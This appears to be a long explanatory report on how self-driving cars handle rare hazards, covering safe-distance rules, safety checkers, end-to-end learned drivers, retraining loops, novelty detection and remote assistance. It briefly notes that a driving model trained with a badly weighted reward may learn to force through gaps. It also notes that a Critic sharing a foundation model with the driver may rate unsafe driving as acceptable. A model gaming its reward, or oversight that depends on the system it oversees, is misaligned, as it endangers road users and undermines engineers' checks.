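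The formula addresses the long tail of rare events because it depends only on how hard the front car brakes. Engineers do not have to list every possible cause, such as a dog, a sofa or a burst tyre.

The assumed values are the weak point. Suppose the rear car keeps a gap of 15 metres on the assumption that the front car will brake at no more than 4 m/s², but the front car brakes at 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car hits it while going about 26 mph faster. Assuming unlimited braking avoids this, but it means treating every car ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that no driver can avoid such assumptions, so regulators should set reasonable values openly, with different ones for robots and people and for wet or icy roads.

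*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) examined the difficulty of setting different values for different roads. If the rear car is on a patch of ice and can brake at only 2 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s² on dry road, the safe gap in the example rises from 40 metres to more than 95. Keeping that gap everywhere would be impractical. Engineers can instead divide the operational design domain into small pieces with their own values, but then the car has to recognise which piece it is in, because a proof that assumes dry asphalt does not hold on black ice.

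### A checker that can overrule the planner

Proving that a large planner always obeys such rules is hard, and for a neural network it may be hopeless. Engineers can avoid the problem with a doer/checker design. The doer is the ordinary driving software, which can be as complex as its developer likes. The checker is a small program that compares each situation or command with the safety rules and takes over when the doer breaks them. In his 2018 slides, Koopman made the checker entirely responsible for safety, so engineers need to build only the checker to a high standard. To keep it simple, they can define the safe region more narrowly than it really is, which leaves the car less freedom to move.

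RSS fits this design well. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a version with a switch between the main driving system and a simple program. When the safe-distance condition fails, the switch gives control to the simple program, which carries out the proper response. The switch hands control back only when the condition holds with some margin, presumably to avoid rapid switching back and forth. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had turned off in Tempe, was a rough checker of this kind.

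The checker relies on perception for the positions and speeds of other road users. Koopman's slides suggest validating a self-driving car's controls with ordinary software methods and its planning with a doer/checker pair, but for perception they show only three question marks. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a review of safety guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems, found that researchers usually spell out their modelling assumptions but leave those about perception underspecified.

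A safety checker can allow for perception errors if their size is limited. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts from a contract that states which true situations could have produced each sensor reading. The car then acts as if the riskiest of them were true. If the camera puts the car ahead at 40 metres and the contract allows an error of 4 metres, the checker uses 36 metres. The proof that the car stays safe holds only if perception errors stay within the contract, and completely missing a pedestrian would normally fall outside it.

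Mobileye's reply to the perception problem is redundancy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three sensing systems based on different technologies, which decide by majority whether a situation is dangerous. If each system misses a danger, or sees one that isn't there, with probability at most p per hour, then

$$P(\text{dangerous sensing error})\le 6\,c\,p^2$$

where c measures how far the systems fail together (1 means independently). If c = 1, one error in a billion hours requires each system to fail at most once in about 77,000 hours, which a company can test with recorded data. If c = 100, the requirement rises to about 775,000 hours. They argue that c should be small because, for example, fog makes a camera miss objects but makes lidar see ghosts. That is plausible for fog. But measuring c directly would mean waiting for two systems to fail together, which is the rare event they were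 trying not to wait for.

Mobileye still keeps a separate failure target for perception and runs a camera-only system alongside a lidar-based one. Anyone assessing such a car would need evidence for both targets. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) found that failures in driving decisions, including failures of safety monitors, affected safety far more than perception failures did. But its model treated perception failures as rare, so the result doesn't show whether real perception is good enough.

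### A guard on a learned driver

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, August 2026) adds a safety guard to TransFuser v6, an end-to-end model, without retraining it. The guard applies five rules, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and how sharply the car may steer at a given speed. The obstacle rule uses an RSS-style stopping distance. Each rule limits either the throttle and brake or the steering. If the model's command exceeds a limit, the guard replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies all five rules.

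They tested it on Fail2Drive, a set of 200 simulated routes that average 219 metres and cover 17 kinds of rare hazard. The routes come in pairs that share the same road and hazard, but one route has familiar objects and the other has objects that look different or are arranged differently. They drove each route three times, and these are the results on the unfamiliar half.

| Result | Model alone | With guard |
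|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score (progress minus penalties) | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Pedestrian collisions | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collisions with fixed objects | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Vehicle collisions | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard prevented more than a third of the failures on unfamiliar routes. In one case the model classified a painted wall as open road and accelerated towards it. The guard stopped the car because its radar check responds to any solid object on the path. Supporters of general rules hope for this kind of result, since nobody had written a rule about painted walls.

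The collision counts are small, though. In 300 runs, pedestrian collisions fell from 19 to 9 and vehicle collisions from 14 to 10, and the second drop could easily be due to chance. The scores for the model alone came from a public leaderboard, so part of the gain may come from differences between the two set-ups.

The guard also made the car worse at what it already did well. On the familiar routes, clean completions fell slightly, from 93.3% to 92.3%. On Bench2Drive, another benchmark of situations the model knew well, they fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, so failures rose about fivefold. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe this as a downside of conservative margins, and they argue that benchmarks should not treat a cautious stop like a collision. A collision is worse, but a taxi that is too slow on nine routes out of ten will annoy other drivers and may tempt some into risky overtaking.

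The guard can slow the car and limit its steering, but it cannot plan a better route. When the model planned a path into the oncoming lane, no acceptable command remained, so the guard stopped the car. The simulator counts this as a timeout, but on a real road it could leave the car stopped in front of approaching traffic.

### Where the rules come from

Five rules are few enough for people to write and check by hand. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) has 19, from avoiding pedestrians to keeping the ride comfortable. These rules often conflict. For example, a Waymo car swerved out of its lane to avoid hitting a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it. A designer must therefore rank the rules, and 19 rules allow more than 10³⁵ orders.

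Chang and colleagues made this manageable by ranking groups of rules. Their ranking matched people's preferences between pairs of trajectories about 81% of the time, close to the 84% of the time that a typical person agreed with the majority. But the best ranking depended on the situation. When several pedestrians walked close to the car, the standard ranking favoured dodging them, while most people wanted the car to hold its course. Adjusting the ranking for each situation brings back some of the case-by-case work that general rules were meant to avoid.

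In *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026) tried to automate rule writing. They gave a language model a driving goal, German traffic rules and principles of vehicle physics, some of them generated by ChatGPT. The model listed conditions for achieving the goal, merged duplicates, translated the conditions into logic, and judged which combinations were necessary or sufficient. A second stage is meant to check the resulting rules for contradictions and unsafe consequences before a car uses them.

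The test covered two scenarios and involved no driving, real or simulated. The model reduced eight conditions to four for merging into heavy traffic, and eight to six for holding a constant speed on a highway. Some of the results are wrong. One rule implies that a car has a safe distance in front and behind whenever traffic is not dense, which is false if another car is tailgating it on an otherwise empty road. The model also classified one set of conditions as sufficient for holding a constant speed, even though they did not require the road to be free of obstacles. Rehan and colleagues leave automated detection of conflicts with existing rules to future work, and the project is far from producing rules that a checker could enforce.

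### Tempe, the school bus and the flood

A distance rule could have prevented the Tempe crash, in which Uber's car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, but only with better perception than Uber had. RSS requires a car to brake if a pedestrian without priority enters the road while the car still has room to stop. Uber's software had no such rule. With the values from the following-distance example, a car at Uber's speed needs about 61 metres to stop, so it would have had to respond about 3.2 seconds before impact. Uber's sensors had been tracking the woman for more than two seconds by then. A checker that relied on the software's mistaken predictions of her path would not have triggered braking, but one that used her measured position and movement, whatever her classification, would have had a good chance of preventing the crash.

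Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and a co-author of RSS, said the crash showed how hard it is to interpret sensor data, according to The Drive's *Intel Responds to Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*. CTech's *Accidents Like Uber's Could Hurt Already Fragile Trust in Autonomous Cars* reported that Mobileye ran its own software on the police video and detected the woman about one second before impact. That would have been too late for the distance rule to prevent the crash, but the software was working from a poor-quality video filmed off a monitor, and a real camera would have captured more detail. Mobileye also argued in *When it comes to AV safety experience counts* that nobody can skip the work of "identifying and closing hundreds of corner cases". So the company behind RSS was recommending a good deal of case-by-case fixing for perception.

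The rule would probably not prevent a car from illegally passing the stopped school bus, because the car can do so and still keep a safe distance from everyone it can see, which was part of Waymo's defence in Atlanta. RSS does require care about people the car cannot see, but it lets the car assume that they will behave reasonably. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not jump into the road, and they conclude that it need not slow down very much beside a parked bus.

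These assumptions are meant to keep the car from becoming too cautious. If it had to expect a child to run out from behind every parked vehicle, it would drive very slowly down most city streets. But it is unsafe to assume that no child will run out from behind a school bus, where children do step out. RSS allows different assumptions for different places, so a designer could make the car wait. However, someone would first have to think of school buses, and the car's perception system would have to recognise their flashing lights.

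The flood is also outside the distance rule as written, because water is not a road user and may not be an obstacle. NHTSA describes the danger as the car losing control. Waymo's car had detected the water but only slowed down. If a checker had treated the water as a wall, the same formula would have required the car to start braking about 54 metres away at 40 mph. But the car would then also stop for many harmless puddles, unless its sensors could judge the water's depth.

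## Training one model to drive instead of writing rules

A safety checker can stop a car from driving into floodwater, but the car still needs a planner to decide where to go instead. In the 2021 paper *Autonomy 2.0*, Jain and colleagues argued that engineers should train the whole driving system on recorded human driving instead of writing this planner by hand. If that works, engineers won't have to anticipate each situation and write a rule for it.

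### The cost of one more rule

A hand-tuned planner picks the trajectory with the lowest weighted sum of costs, so each weight matters only relative to the others. Suppose engineers add a cost for passing close to parked cars, because a door might open. On a narrow street, the car may then cross the centre line. The engineers raise the weight on staying in lane, and the car gets stuck behind a delivery van. A planner with 20 cost terms has 190 pairs that can conflict this way, and adding another term creates 20 more pairs.

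Jain and colleagues also complained that engineers waited days or weeks to try such a change on the road, where they could never repeat a scene exactly. Simulation helped little because engineers also wrote the behaviour of the simulated drivers and pedestrians by hand. Rule-based planning needs very accurate perception, so the cars carried expensive sensors, which kept fleets small.

They proposed to learn the planner from recordings of human drivers, and to learn the simulator from the same kind of recordings so that simulated traffic would react as real traffic does. Because the US has about five crashes per million miles, they thought capturing the long tail of rare events would probably take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, which only ordinary cars with cheap sensors could collect. Those sensors were less accurate. On one standard test of detecting cars, the single-camera system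 they cited scored 22% and the high-definition lidar system 75%, although they noted that the gap was closing.

They left some large questions open, including how much data would be enough, how to measure a simulator's realism, and how a car should detect a situation unlike anything in its training.

### Learning by imitation

To train an end-to-end model, a developer first records what the cameras saw at each moment and what the human driver did next. The network receives the images and outputs a path. The training program measures how far this path is from the human's, works out how much each of the network's parameters contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this over the whole collection of recordings to reduce the average error

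$$L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left\lVert \pi_\theta(o_t)-a_t\right\rVert^2$$

where oₜ is what the sensors recorded, aₜ is what the human did, and π_θ is the network with parameters θ. In a modular system, engineers train the perception network separately to match hand-drawn labels. Here, an error in the path also changes the layers that process the images, so they learn to pick out whatever matters for driving.

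The weakness of imitation is that small errors compound. Suppose a model makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong, and consider a one-minute drive of T = 600 decisions. If the model recovered at once from every mistake, it would spend an average of 0.06 decisions off course. But a mistake can take the car to a position that the human drivers never reached, such as half over the kerb, and the recordings contain no example of how to get back. In the worst case the car stays off course for the rest of the drive, and the average becomes

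$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t)\approx\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}=\frac{600^2}{2\times 10{,}000}=18$$

which is 300 times as many.

An open-loop test, which only compares predicted paths with recorded ones, will miss this because the recording puts the car back in the right place before each new prediction. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *WOD-E2E* that on nuScenes, a popular collection of driving data, a program can score well by extrapolating the car's past motion without using camera images. *From Failures to Fixes* (Xia, Ma and colleagues, 2025) includes a network of that kind, which completed none of the 220 simulated routes when it had to drive them itself.

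The remedy is to train in a closed loop, where the model's own decisions determine what it sees next. The model drives in a simulator, drifts off course, and learns from the situations its errors created. It can keep learning to copy human drivers, or the developer can switch to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model receives rewards for progress and penalties for collisions or illegal manoeuvres, and adjusts its driving to earn more reward. This doesn't require a recording of the correct driving, which helps with dangers that human drivers seldom met or handled badly.

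In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe imitation followed by reinforcement learning as the common training method. They argue that imitation alone tends to produce a model no better than a good human driver, while rewards for safety can improve it further. They also concede that the result depends on the reward and the simulator. For example, if the penalty for delay is too high, the model will learn to force its way through gaps.

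### How far each company has gone

Tesla appears to have gone furthest in replacing written rules with a trained model. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single neural network that turns camera input into control commands. A human driver still has to supervise it in private cars. When Tesla began a taxi pilot in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in the passenger seat. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) groups Tesla with Wayve and Waabi as companies developing networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands.

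Waymo trains its system end to end but builds it from distinct parts and checks its output. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one part of the model combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and another, based on Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. During training, corrections flow through the entire model. The model also produces explicit lists of objects and a map of the road, which engineers and other programs can inspect. A separate validation layer checks each path before the car follows it.

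Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo gave no figures to support this in the interview or the accompanying blog post, and Axios noted that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its head start. The engineering argument is still good, because a checker can inspect an explicit list of objects.

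Nvidia sells driving software to carmakers and has published a family of driving models called Alpamayo. In these models, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) first writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why. A second network then turns the images, the instruction and the explanation into a path. Every step from sensors to path is learned, but some of the information passes through readable text.

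The term "end-to-end" covers quite different designs. Tesla's approach comes closest to what Jain and colleagues proposed, including the use of cheap cameras. Waymo adopted the learned planner and simulator but kept its lidar, detailed maps and an independent check.

### Scores on rare situations

Xu and colleagues at Waymo built a benchmark to test end-to-end models in rare situations. A program searched Waymo's driving logs for unusual events in 11 categories, including construction zones, debris, and vehicles cutting in. In one sample of 6.4 million miles, it kept about 0.1%, and about 0.03% remained after people discarded the false hits. The benchmark has 4,021 driving segments with such events, each with views from eight cameras. For a chosen moment in each segment, experts scored three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10, and a model gets a high score if its own path is close to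 one the experts rated highly. This is fairer than comparing the model's path only with the one a human driver took, because there is often more than one good path.

The best published models have similar scores. The top ten listed in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) scored between 7.84 and 8.08, and Seo and Joa's own version of Alpamayo 1.5 reached 8.14. An average like this is a poor measure of the worst cases. A model could get 8.1 by scoring 8.5 on nine scenes in ten and 4.5 on the tenth, even if the tenth had a child in the road. The test is also open-loop, so it cannot measure how errors compound.

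The benchmark's situations are rare for a person, but Waymo's fleet encounters them daily, since 0.03% of its four million miles a week is about 1,200 miles. The events that make the long tail dangerous may occur once in ten million miles, so a benchmark drawn from a sample of that size will contain very few of them.

Closed-loop tests suggest that learned drivers perform much worse when a hazard looks unfamiliar. Without its safety guard, the model that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested failed more than four times as often on routes with unfamiliar objects as on matching routes with familiar objects.

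Nebot and Berrio Perez write that models trained on millions of hours of driving respond appropriately to construction zones, emergency vehicles and odd pedestrian behaviour, although nobody programmed them to. They give no failure rates for these situations. A car that failed at one construction zone in fifty would be unacceptable as a taxi, even though its handling of the others would be impressive in a demonstration. The behaviour also needn't show general understanding, because millions of hours of recordings include many construction zones.

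### Russell's objection

In a 2020 podcast for the Carnegie Council, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave a more basic reason to doubt imitation. He didn't think a system trained to behave like the human driver in every recorded case would be safe, however many cases there were. People cope with the unexpected because they know what they want, including not killing anyone, and roughly how the world works, such as which pedal makes the car go. A system trained only on examples of inputs and outputs lacks both the goals and the knowledge of how the world works.

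His alternative came from chess programs, which reach positions that nobody has played before within a few moves. They cope by looking ahead. For each action a available in the current situation s, the program considers the possible results s′, how likely each is and how good it would be, and then chooses

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,U(s')$$

The probabilities P make up the model of the world, and the values U describe the program's intended goals. Neither has to come from a recording of the same situation. Russell said that Waymo and some other leading groups already worked this way and were right to.

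Russell also set a standard for reliability. A taxi driver who works eight hours a day for ten years spends about 100 million seconds at the wheel and should have no serious accident in that time. Russell thought people would expect a machine to be ten times better, making one serious mistake in a billion seconds, and that no company was close. At an assumed average speed of 20 mph, Waymo's 271 million driverless miles took about 49 billion seconds. Waymo easily meets the standard if only the crashes that caused serious injury or death count, since there were some three of them. It would fail if all of its roughly 182 injury crashes counted, at about one per 270 million seconds, though other drivers caused many of those. Russell was criticising pure imitation, which Waymo has never relied on, so its record doesn't refute him.

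Looking ahead is harder in traffic than in chess, because a chess program can compute exactly how each move changes the board, while a self-driving car has to predict how a cyclist will respond if it edges forward. Developers therefore train a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop depending on what the car does. This network also learns from data, so its predictions may be poor in the unusual situations where they matter most.

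So far, developers have described world models mainly as training grounds. The world model Waymo (2026) introduced in February generates artificial camera and lidar data. In one example, the simulation begins with a real recording and continues with generated images as the car evades a vehicle coming the wrong way. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, the model draws on Genie 3, a world model from Google DeepMind, and can turn an ordinary dashcam video into a scene as Waymo's sensors would record it.

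Reinforcement learning in such a simulator supplies both things Russell found missing, because the reward defines the car's goals and the simulator shows the results of its actions. But the car does most of this learning before the trip. On the road, it mainly applies what it has already learned, plus whatever its path predictions and validation layer add. A truly new situation may require it to work out the consequences of its actions on the spot.

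A developer with a powerful simulator can still fail to simulate the right situations. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) states that closed-loop simulation lets the company discover and test some of the rarest events before its cars encounter them. Two months after Waymo announced the new world model, its cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio and past closure signs in Phoenix.

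### Reasoning in words

Language models offer another way to handle situations missing from the driving data, because they have learned about the world from text. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, give the example of a ball that rolls into the street. A system that infers a child may follow will slow down before any child is visible. Waymo's example is a burning car beside a lane that is physically clear. The language model can still signal that the taxi should turn round or take another route.

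Slow reasoning is a serious obstacle because a car's controls have to respond within milliseconds. At 40 mph, a car travels 18 metres during one second of reasoning. Yu and colleagues conclude that nobody has solved this problem. Waymo found language models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space, so it uses them only for hints and leaves immediate driving to faster networks.

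The same August 2026 post also gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand, whose signals the model is supposed to help the car interpret. But the Waymo car that collided in May at a junction where an officer was directing traffic seems to have interpreted the signal correctly and then failed to retain it.

Tests of reasoning models give mixed results. The 2025 survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* found that their performance on Waymo's long-tail benchmark varied more than that of models without language. The reasoning is also often wrong. In one scene, Alpamayo's explanation called for a lane change that the road did not allow, and the car left the recorded path to follow it.

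Seo and Joa, of Seoul National University, measured how much Alpamayo's reasoning contributes. Its second network begins with random noise and refines it into a path over several steps. At each step they calculated the refinement v twice, with the written explanation and without it, and blended the two:

$$v=v_{\text{without}}+w\,(v_{\text{with}}-v_{\text{without}})$$

Setting w to 0 removes the explanation's influence, and setting it to 1 gives the normal model. The researchers also trained a small controller to choose w at each step. They then had the model drive through 300 ten-second scenes that a simulator had reconstructed from real drives. A run passed if the car stayed on the road and caused no frontal or side collision.

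| Influence of the reasoning | Scenes passed | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 243 | 21 |
| Half | 254 | 10 |
| Full (normal model) | 252 | 13 |
| Chosen at each step | 262 | 7 |

The reasoning may help a little, but with one run per scene, the gains from 243 to 252 and from 252 to 262 could each easily be chance. On a separate set of 358 scenes, planned paths were 3% closer to the human driver's with the reasoning removed and 10% closer with its influence halved, so the reasoning seems to affect Alpamayo's planned paths too strongly.

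Even the best version failed 38 scenes, about one failure for every 80 seconds of driving. That is far short of a production car's performance, but the test was harsh because the model could make a new plan only every two and a half seconds.

### The retraining loop

To patch a learned driving model, developers have to find or make examples of better behaviour and train the model on them, because it has no cost term to edit.

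In Waymo's description of its version of this loop, a program called the Critic scans the fleet's driving and flags poor behaviour. Other software generates better alternatives for the same events, and Waymo adds them to the training data. The retrained model then drives in the simulator while the Critic checks whether it has improved, and Waymo releases it if it passes a safety review. In 2026, Waymo said the Critic was reviewing millions of road miles a week and tens of billions in simulation.

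Waymo argues that without a good Critic, the driving model would be evaluating its own driving. But the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model. If that model represents the appearance of deep water incorrectly, the simulator may render it wrongly and the Critic may rate driving through it as acceptable. Incidents that people outside the company notice, such as the school-bus violations in Austin, are valuable partly because detecting them doesn't depend on that model.

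Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a loop that tries to broaden each fix beyond the original failure before retraining. A program named Meteor finds a failure, proposes a reason for it, and searches millions of hours of recordings for cases that would confirm or refute that reason. For instance, if the car missed a low, dark object on the road, Meteor might propose that the car underrates small, low-contrast obstacles. When the search confirms a general weakness, a second program, Genario, generates synthetic versions with different shapes, positions, weather and light. Mobileye deliberately leaves out combinations of circumstances that will never recur. It published no measurements with this account, so it is unclear how often the proposed reasons are right.

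In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Chang, Shen and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) propose that developers start even earlier. Before looking at any failures, developers would list the conditions a car must handle, using sources such as driving handbooks and NHTSA's guidance. One condition might be giving way to public service vehicles. If a car then hit a parked fire engine, engineers would identify which conditions the crash falls under and improve how the car handles all of them, hoping to also prevent a crash with a school bus.

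Their mathematics compares the two strategies. Suppose there are M unknown failure scenarios, all equally likely, and a fix for a single scenario works with probability p_R. The expected number of encounters before the developer has fixed everything is

$$E[T_R]=\frac{M}{p_R}\sum_{s=1}^{M}\frac1s$$

If the scenarios fall into K equal groups, and an attempt to fix a whole group works with probability p_P, the number is

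$$E[T_P]=\frac{K}{p_P}\sum_{s=1}^{K}\frac1s$$

With 1,000 scenarios, the results are:

| Strategy | Chance that a fix works | Encounters needed |
|---|---|---|
| One scenario at a time | 50% | 15,000 |
| Groups of 100 | 5% | 590 |
| Groups of 10 | 5% | 10,400 |
| Groups of 2 | 5% | 68,000 |

Broad fixes can therefore work better overall than narrow ones even if they are much less reliable, provided the groups are large. The earlier calculation of residual failures also supports this.

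The formulas can't show that such groups exist. They are based on the assumptions that one successful update repairs every scenario in a group and that retraining never damages anything else. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage disappears if failures have little in common, and they leave open how to find the right conditions, match failures to them, and choose the remedy. They present no driving experiment. In their calculation, the developer still waits for one failure from each group. To prevent that first failure, testers would have to try each condition on the list before the cars carry passengers. Uber knew enough to do this with jaywalkers before the Tempe crash.

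Their main example is weaker than it looks. They say the same driving system was involved in a fatal crash into a fire engine in 2023 and a potentially fatal crash beside a school bus in 2025, and infer that someone had patched only the first case. But the news reports they cite concern two separate products. The 2023 crash involved a Tesla on Autopilot, while in 2025 a Tesla on Full Self-Driving knocked down child-sized dummies. Tesla had rebuilt Full Self-Driving as one network between the two incidents.

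### What retraining fixes and what it breaks

Xia and colleagues tested targeted retraining on several older end-to-end models. Each drove 220 short simulated routes, a language model read the logs and summarised what had gone wrong, and it then picked relevant clips from a library of 1,000 for further training. In the full version, the language model also reviewed its own selection, replaced redundant clips and filled gaps. The results for the three models that could complete any routes at all, as a percentage of routes, were:

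| Model | Before retraining | Random clips | Clips matched to failures | Matched and reviewed clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 8.1 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| VAD | 8.5 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| TCP | 22.3 | 20.0 | 21.2 | 23.9 |

Training on clips that matched the failures, the obvious way to patch a learned model, made all three models worse. Only the reviewed selection helped, adding about three routes per model. A gain that small could be chance for any one model, but all three improved. Xia and colleagues don't describe a separate set of routes for finding the failures, so the gains may not carry over to new roads.

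The retraining also didn't remove a whole class of failures. UniAD's success rate in emergency-braking scenarios rose only from 20% to 23%. A newer model, the one that received the safety guard, completes 99% of routes on the same benchmark. Better design and training from the start evidently achieved far more than these repairs.

Seo and Joa found a similar problem when they retrained Alpamayo's path-making network directly on Waymo's benchmark. Its score on unseen scenes fell slightly, from 8.24 to 8.19. Training only the small controller outside the network instead raised the score to 8.30. They had only 120 scenes to train on, and a company with millions might do better. Still, engineers can remove an addition outside the model if it causes trouble, whereas retraining the model may change behaviour that nobody meant to touch.

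Developers will have to keep retraining their models, even if they do it well, because streets change. A former safety adviser to NHTSA makes this point in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, noting that a model trained on one city's buses can fail in a city with different ones. Cruise's software, for example, rejected lidar data that had correctly located the rear of the articulated bus its car hit.

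Koopman suspects that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour especially hard to remove. He reasons that such a system learns sophisticated behaviour with little engineering effort, but when some of that behaviour is dangerous, engineers have to guess which training data will change it. He was thinking of Waymo's school-bus violations, which continued after the data collection in Austin. He acknowledges that this is speculation, and the Waymo case supports it only weakly, because at least some of those violations had other explanations. A proper test would involve training the same bad behaviour into a modular system and an end-to-end one, then comparing how much work it took to remove it from each.

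## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and getting help

Developers use retraining and general safety rules to increase the number of situations a car can handle. Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that trying to collect every edge case doesn't work. A developer who agrees can instead try to make unfamiliar situations survivable. The car has to detect that it can't handle the situation, slow down, and either stop somewhere safe or ask a person for help. Engineers then use the event to improve the software.

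Koopman thinks the industry has already conceded that it can't train for everything, because it employs people to help its cars remotely.

### Noticing that something is unfamiliar

The simplest warning sign is a network's own uncertainty. A network that classifies objects gives each class it knows a probability pₖ, and engineers can measure how widely it spreads these probabilities:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

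H is zero when one class gets all the probability and largest when every class gets the same. If an object scores 40% cyclist, 35% pedestrian and 25% vehicle, H is high and the car can slow down. But the network can only choose among classes it has learned, and it may give 99% to the wrong one. Koopman warns that learned systems tend to be overconfident in edge cases. For example, a network trained on dry and rainy roads might treat a damp road as dry.

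Another method is to train several networks on the same task and compare their answers. On familiar scenes the answers should match, because training pushed all the networks towards the same answer. On an unfamiliar scene, their predictions of where a pedestrian will be in two seconds may differ by metres. However, networks trained on the same data can all give the same wrong answer. Running five full networks also takes about five times as much computing as running one.

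Engineers can also measure how far a scene is from the training data. A network turns each image into a list of numbers z, and the program compares it with the average μ and the spread Σ of the lists from training:

$$D^2=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

A flooded road should score a large distance from training data that had only dry and wet roads, but a new combination of ordinary things may not. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed down because something seemed odd. The dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see. If he had driven between them, he would have caught the leash and dragged the dog.

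Unfamiliar scenes can also be harmless. Olson's example of an edge case is someone carrying a disco ball down the street, which may confuse a car's perception but shouldn't change how it drives. A useful detector therefore has to identify the unfamiliar scenes in which normal driving would be unsafe, which is harder than detecting that a scene is unfamiliar.

The Tempe crash suggests that repeated changes in classification could be a simpler sign that the software can't reliably identify an object. Uber's software had changed its classification of the woman at least twice by 3.8 seconds before impact, when the car still had room to stop. A monitor that watched for such changes could have slowed the car without identifying her, but it would also have slowed the car for many harmless objects.

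Patiño Idarraga and colleagues added a safety guard to a learned driving system. The guard checks for specific hazards rather than for unfamiliar situations. It missed some dangers on unfamiliar routes and held the car back unnecessarily on familiar ones.

### What false alarms cost

If a car asks for help at every false alarm, the company needs people to answer. Waymo drives four million miles a week, so at an assumed average of 20 mph, it has about 1,200 cars moving at any moment. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each car assesses a new scene every ten seconds, one scene in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, and an assistant spends 30 seconds on each request.

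Suppose the detector gives every scene a novelty score. Scores for familiar scenes follow a bell curve, and scores for unfamiliar scenes follow the same curve shifted up by three standard deviations. Engineers choose the score above which the car requests help.

| Familiar scenes that trigger a request | Unfamiliar scenes missed | Missed per hour across the fleet | Requests per hour | Assistants busy on average |
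|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 4 | 21,600 | 180 |
| 1% | 25% | 11 | 4,350 | 36 |
| 0.1% | 54% | 23 | 450 | 4 |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% frees 32 assistants but doubles the number of unfamiliar scenes the cars miss. Because of this trade-off, Koopman warns in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* against counting how often a car asks for help if managers are under pressure to reduce the number. At the 1% setting, more than 99% of requests are false alarms, so assistants may struggle to stay alert for the real ones.

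If cars request help independently, the number of busy assistants stays close to the average. At the 1% setting, 54 assistants would almost always be enough, although a real company would need more at busy times of day. The calculation fails when one event makes hundreds of cars request help at once.

### Four conditions for remote help

In July 2026 Koopman set out four conditions for remote assistance to work:

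- The car has to know when to ask.
- The assistant has to understand the scene, which may mean reviewing what happened before the request. A live picture of a person on the ground doesn't show whether the car hit them or they tripped.
- The assistant needs enough time and control to solve the problem. Understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds or longer, and company policy may forbid moving the car remotely.
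- The company has to keep dangerous mistakes by assistants rare, through training and monitoring, because the car often can't detect them.

Koopman argues that every self-driving incident in the news is a failure to meet one of these conditions. This is nearly true by definition, because almost any driving mistake counts as a failure to ask for help. The car that drove into floodwater in San Antonio had recognised the water, so a better planner could have prevented the incident without an assistant's help. The conditions are more useful for judging what happens after a car has asked for help.

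### What the companies' assistants do

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistants. All seven refused to disclose how often assistants step in, which would show how much the cars depend on people, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. They did describe what assistants are allowed to do.

| Company | What assistants can do | Staffing and location |
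|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | About 70 on duty at any time, half in the US and half in the Philippines |
| Tesla | Advise, change the route, and as a last resort drive the car at up to 10 mph | Austin and Palo Alto, number not given |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | Several US centres, number not given |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information and advice | Texas and Pittsburgh, 12-hour shifts |
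| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | One centre in Las Vegas |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour | A "relatively small number" in Ann Arbor, Michigan |
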